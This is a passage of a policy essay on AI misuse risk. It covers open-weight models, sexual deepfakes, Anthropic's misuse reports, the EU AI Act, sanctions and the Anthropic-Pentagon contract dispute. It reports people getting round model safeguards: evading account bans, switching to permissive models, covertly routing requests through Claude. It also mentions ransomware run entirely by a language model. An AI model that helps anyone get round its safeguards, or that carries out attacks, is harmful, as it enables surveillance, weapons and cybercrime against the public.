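4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk, compared with older technology or with closed models.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to any added risk.
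6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Fraudulent email illustrates the steps. An open model can write a convincing message, but criminals already wrote such messages without one, and filters can catch them whether a person or a model wrote them. A study that shows only that a model can write the message covers only the first step. Kapoor and colleagues reviewed seven studies of misuse and found six incomplete in similar ways. They concluded that the six had failed to show an increase in risk, not that the studies were wrong.

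The fifth step often leads them to favor downstream defenses, which act after someone has obtained a model. They suggest that the best point to stop a biological attack may come after the attacker has the information. One such defense is screening orders for synthetic DNA, which works regardless of which model the customer used. The risk-chain model supports this approach, because making one unavoidable step very hard would stop most weak attackers even if AI made all the other steps easy.

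The usual reply is that the fourth step requires evidence that may arrive too late. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, accept that no one has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open models, but deny that this shows the models are safe. Because models are improving quickly and nobody can recall published weights, waiting for clear proof of harm could do great damage. Özcan and colleagues want developers to publish a powerful model's weights only after showing that they can manage the risks.

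Kapoor and colleagues agree that release is irreversible, and they concede that their framework does not cover unknown dangers or weigh the benefits of release against the risks. The disagreement is mainly about whether to require proof of harm before restricting a release or proof of safety before allowing one. Requiring proof of harm is reasonable for email fraud, where each mistake is small and filters can improve, but much harder to defend for a pathogen that could kill millions. However, no developer can rule out every future misuse, so a strict requirement to prove safety would stop all releases.

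NTIA's plan to use closed models as an early warning leaves little time to act. Sebastian Raschka, an AI researcher, calculated in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026) that the best open model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. For cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap at six to seven months in "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" (October 2026). METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI models, reports that the 153-person laboratory trial took a team of four more than a year and cost $1.9 million. An open model would match the closed one before a trial that long had ended.

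METR expects future trials to go faster, and $1.9 million is a small sum for the leading AI companies. But controls on closed models alone delay attackers' access to each new capability by only a few months. A rule against publishing dangerous weights could delay it longer, but only if it applied in China too. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was already about six months behind, so an American ban would have left attackers with the stronger Chinese model.

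### Sexual images of real people and children

Biological attacks using AI are still only predicted, but individuals using open models to make sexual images are already doing harm on a large scale, as NTIA also found. This is the only threat for which Kapoor and colleagues worked through all six steps and found "considerable marginal risk".

People made such images long before current AI, with Photoshop and later with face-swapping software. A bot on the messaging service Telegram had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women by 2020. Open image models made the abuse easier and more personal. Someone can retrain one on pictures of a particular woman and share it, so that people with no technical skill can make images of her. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse could overwhelm the police.

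These models run on an ordinary laptop or even a phone, so the paper considers it generally infeasible to stop them spreading. Better safeguards on future models wouldn't help much either, because abusers could keep using the old ones. Critics of open release fear the same situation in biology, where proof of harm would also come after publication. The paper instead recommends action against models altered for abuse and against the distribution of the images. The nonprofit Stop NCII already coordinates the removal of known images across online platforms. Such efforts have less effect on encrypted services and small anonymous sites.

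The European Union's ban on "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, took effect on December 2, 2026 ("AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying," European Commission, December 2026). It also covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material ("EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force," The National Law Review, July 2026). App makers usually need customers to find them, which makes them easier for regulators to find too. An abuser who runs an open model on his own laptop doesn't need an app, and the police may learn of him only when he shares the pictures.

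## Who is caught misusing AI, and whether institutions can be bound

Companies that run closed models search their usage records for misuse, but an open model's developer has no record of what someone does with it on his own laptop. The fullest published report on misuse found in such records is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which describes accounts the company banned between December 2025 and August 2026.

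### Who appears in company reports

Anthropic covers seven kinds of harm but doesn't total its cases by type of user, so the table below does. It counts each case study once, and also counts each of the seven Chinese AI companies that Anthropic accuses of copying its model Claude by training on Claude's answers. The state-linked column includes contractors and state-supported researchers.

| Harm area | State-linked | Companies | Criminals, activists and other non-state actors | Unclear |
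|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | 1 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Covert influence | 4 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Surveillance | 8 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Conventional weapons | 4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Biology | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraud | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Copying Claude | 0 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 21 | 11 | 8 | 4 |

Some of these classifications are judgment calls. One hacking group in China included two undergraduates and collected material that suited Chinese intelligence, but Anthropic doesn't tie it to a government, so it is classified as unclear. Anthropic picked these cases because they were notable or new, so the totals don't show how common each kind of misuse is.

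States account for most of the surveillance cases. A consultant working with Mali's intelligence service used a single Claude subscription to design a system that monitors about 25 million SIM cards across the country's three mobile networks. The consultant removed the warrant requirement from the part of the system that writes dossiers on individual phone numbers. Anthropic banned the account, but the system kept running because the agency operates it on its own computers with a locally installed model.

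Individuals also gained a great deal. One French-speaking activist used stolen access keys to target 42 organizations connected with European politics, broke into at least 14, and then built a search engine that let anyone search by name for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic concludes that it is no longer possible to tell from an attacker's sophistication whether a state is behind the attack. This supports the worry in Sandberg and Nelson's model that AI could raise weak actors' chances of success at every step.

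In *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, Happe, Cito and Wachter (2026) reviewed earlier abuse reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and found that attackers used models to work faster but rarely to do anything new. They also note that in July 2026 researchers documented the first ransomware operation carried out entirely by a language model.

In covert influence campaigns, states had the advantage of an audience, which AI doesn't supply. Most of the material Anthropic found drew little or no genuine engagement. The widest reach came through state media, and one Russian operation broadcast daily on a radio station in the Central African Republic.

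LKM Company, a French advertising agency, used Claude to fill about 70 fake news sites with at least 8,913 articles in some 20 languages, but most of those that Anthropic identified drew little visible engagement. By contrast, people producing content for Russian state media used Claude to write stories that established outlets such as Sputnik and RIA Novosti then published. Even in that case, one Telegram post that Anthropic matched to Claude's output had only about 2,000 views.

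### The biology cases

None of Anthropic's five biology cases looks like the lone attacker whom biosecurity researchers fear. All five involved working scientists in places where Anthropic doesn't offer its service, and the company doesn't claim that any of them meant harm. Four had stated ties to a government or army:

- A grant application proposed altering a mosquito-borne virus in ways that could make it more dangerous, with the work to take place at a military research institute.
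- A laboratory associated with a state sought funding to study how poxviruses evade the immune system.
- Two researchers in state-supported programs used Claude to study or redesign toxins, mostly with medical aims.

In the remaining case, a researcher planned experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic mentions a "credible institutional context" but no government.

Anthropic's filters blocked the first application and kept the bird flu researcher on its weakest models. They let the toxin projects through because Anthropic had designed the filters to stop novices from making known biological weapons. Safeguards aimed at amateurs may therefore do little to stop a trained scientist working for a state.

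Banning accounts also had limited effect. The operator of the platform behind the first application regained access within days, then began using other companies' more permissive models for questions that Claude would refuse. Anthropic now thinks it can safely offer its strongest biology capabilities only to vetted users. Vetting could keep out laboratories in rival states, but a government laboratory in a friendly country would probably pass.

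An institutional tie is also weak evidence of misuse. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity by what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science. These cases show that states are interested in using AI for research with possible military uses, but not that any state used Claude to build a biological weapon.

### Who is missing

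Companies' misuse reports cover people who broke the company's rules. Anthropic's rules bar all users in China, Russia and Iran, so a Chinese police officer breaks them just by logging in, while an American agency with a contract breaks them only if it does something the contract forbids. The Pentagon's use of Claude for targeting, through Palantir's Maven system, therefore doesn't appear in Anthropic's reports.

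Many non-state abusers are missing from the reports too. Claude can't generate images, so Anthropic has no cases of people using it to make fake nudes, and users of downloaded models don't appear. The reports are good evidence that rival states misuse AI on a large scale, but they contain very little information about lawful misuse by the developers' own governments, which is the main concern of many civil-rights campaigners.

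Expert surveys avoid this bias, but they measure opinion. In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 risks for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026). They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers.

| | Weapons and cyberattacks | Concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
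| Experts naming it among their top three concerns | 26.8% | 23.5% |
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 under current practices | 21% | 18% |
| The same, with practical countermeasures | 12% | 11% |

A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. The two risks are nearly tied, at 21 and 18 percent, and their margins of error overlap heavily. Surveillance has no ranking of its own because the study's risk list groups it with disinformation and influence, a category that 22.1 percent named as a top concern.

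The survey's categories also don't separate powerful institutions from lone actors. "Weapons and cyberattacks" includes both a terrorist's pathogen and an army's autonomous weapons, and "concentrated power" includes economic inequality. The survey therefore can't show which kind of misuser experts fear more, and it gives little reason to ignore either.

### Europe's list of banned uses

Article 5 of the EU AI Act is the broadest attempt so far to forbid particular uses of AI by powerful institutions. Since February 2, 2025, it has banned:

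- manipulating people, or exploiting their age, disability or poverty, in ways that cause significant harm;
- social scoring that leads to unjustified or unrelated mistreatment;
- predicting that someone will commit a crime solely from a profile of their personality or characteristics;
- building facial recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras;
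- inferring emotions at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons;
- using biometric data to infer a person's race, politics, union membership, religion or sexuality;
- live facial recognition by police in public places, with exceptions.

The ban on crime prediction covers predictions about individuals. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines generally exclude forecasts about places, so software like Geolitica's would usually remain legal.

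Police may use live facial recognition to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, to prevent a terrorist attack or an imminent threat to life, and to locate suspects in listed serious crimes. The country must first pass a law allowing it, and a court or independent authority must approve each use. In an emergency, police can start without approval but must request it within 24 hours.

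The ban doesn't stop police from running facial recognition on recorded footage. The Act treats that as a high-risk use with its own safeguards, but the EU has postponed its high-risk rules until at least December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The Act also excludes systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, points out that a European developer that objected to a military use could rely only on its contract.

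Penalties are harsher for companies than for governments. A company that breaks Article 5 of the EU AI Act can face a fine of up to €35 million or 7 percent of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Each EU country decides how far to fine its own public bodies, so a government can largely spare its police.

An early test came in March 2025, when Hungary's parliament passed a law that let the government ban Pride marches and let police use facial recognition to identify attendees. Attending a banned march is a minor offense, far from the serious crimes listed in the Act, and civil-rights groups argued that the law violated Article 5. But the law took effect in April, four months before any penalties under the Act were available. There is still little record of Article 5 being enforced against public bodies, so its effect on police remains largely unproven.

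### Sanctions on Chinese surveillance companies

Sanctions let a government act against another country's institutions without that country's consent. In October 2019 the US Commerce Department added 28 Chinese organizations to its Entity List, which requires American suppliers to get a license before exporting to them. Twenty were police bodies in the Xinjiang region. The other eight were the camera makers Hikvision and Dahua, the AI companies SenseTime, Megvii, Yitu and iFlytek, and two smaller firms, Meiya Pico and Yixin. The department accused all 28 of involvement in the repression, mass detention and high-tech surveillance of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities.

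The companies survived the sanctions. Hikvision's annual reports show that its revenue rose from about 58 billion yuan in 2019 to about 92 billion in 2024, although annual profit stayed near 12 billion. The sanctions may have contributed to the flat profit, but so may China's slower economy and other American restrictions. SenseTime postponed its stock market debut in December 2021 after the US Treasury barred Americans from investing in it, then raised about $740 million from non-American investors later that month.

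The companies also found ways to keep using American technology. The Financial Times reported in 2023 that iFlytek had rented access to restricted Nvidia chips and that SenseTime had obtained some through intermediaries. By 2026, according to Anthropic, SenseTime was buying transcripts of other people's conversations with Claude to train its own models. Engineers building a system for a Chinese police bureau used Claude unknowingly, because DeepSeek had secretly forwarded their requests to it.

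Sanctions probably raised these companies' costs and may have deterred some foreign customers. There is little sign that the sanctions reduced surveillance in Xinjiang, where the main customer is the Chinese state. Export controls are better suited to scarce goods such as advanced chips than to software that a company can copy, rent or get through a reseller.

### Companies' own limits on military customers

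Developers can refuse to serve an institution, but they can later reverse that decision. OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses until January 2024, when the company deleted those words but kept a ban on using its models to develop weapons or harm people.

In 2018, after employees protested against its work on Maven, Google promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025. Google executives Demis Hassabis and James Manyika wrote at the time that democracies should lead in developing AI. No law required either company to keep its policy, and customers had no say in the change.

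Anthropic kept two limits on its national security customers, and doing so hurt the company. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the appeals court's opinion, reports that Anthropic had loosened its terms for these customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". Like the proposed treaty on autonomous weapons, these limits probably wouldn't cover Maven.

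In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to accept. Anthropic refused on February 26.

President Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with the company, even on work unrelated to the military, and declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. Anthropic challenged these measures in two courts, which reached opposite results.

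In the San Francisco case, Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic on August 27, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. She called the government's record justifying its actions "slim" (US District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). She struck down one of the two designations, along with Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) stresses that her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

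On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about security risks in government purchasing. Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that an overly restricted model might shut down during an operation. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. In Constantin's account, she thought Congress had written the law to stop saboteurs and hostile states, and that it didn't cover a contractor openly enforcing its own terms.

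On October 13 Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted that it would agree, because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90 percent of its classified AI work had already shifted away from Anthropic.

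### Should a supplier limit an elected government?

The government's supporters argue that voters can remove a president but not the head of an AI company. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank aligned with Trump, filed a brief supporting the Pentagon. Its *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* argues that decisions about war must stay with officials accountable to the president and the public. It adds that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates a danger even if it doesn't intend sabotage. A general can't plan an operation around software if its maker might object partway through.

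Anthropic replies that AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. It also warns that the appeals ruling exposes other American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. Companies ordinarily choose what they sell. A promise to obey the law gives little protection where the law is weak, as it was for the intelligence agencies that Biden's AI rules exempted.

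The government's argument is strongest against a supplier that could switch off a system in use. But a contract could require notice and a transition period, and a June 2026 presidential memo already requires suppliers to get the government's approval before disabling or changing a model that troops depend on. Neither measure requires blacklisting a company for terms it stated in advance.

Anthropic's refusal was also far from a veto, since the Pentagon replaced most of the company's classified work within months. The democratic objection would be much stronger if only one company could supply the technology, because its executives could then decide what an elected government was able to do. That is close to the concentration of power that Forethought fears. Buying from several suppliers, as Forethought proposes, would reduce that danger but also make each supplier's limits easier to avoid.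 An army that ran an open-weight model on its own computers could ignore such limits.
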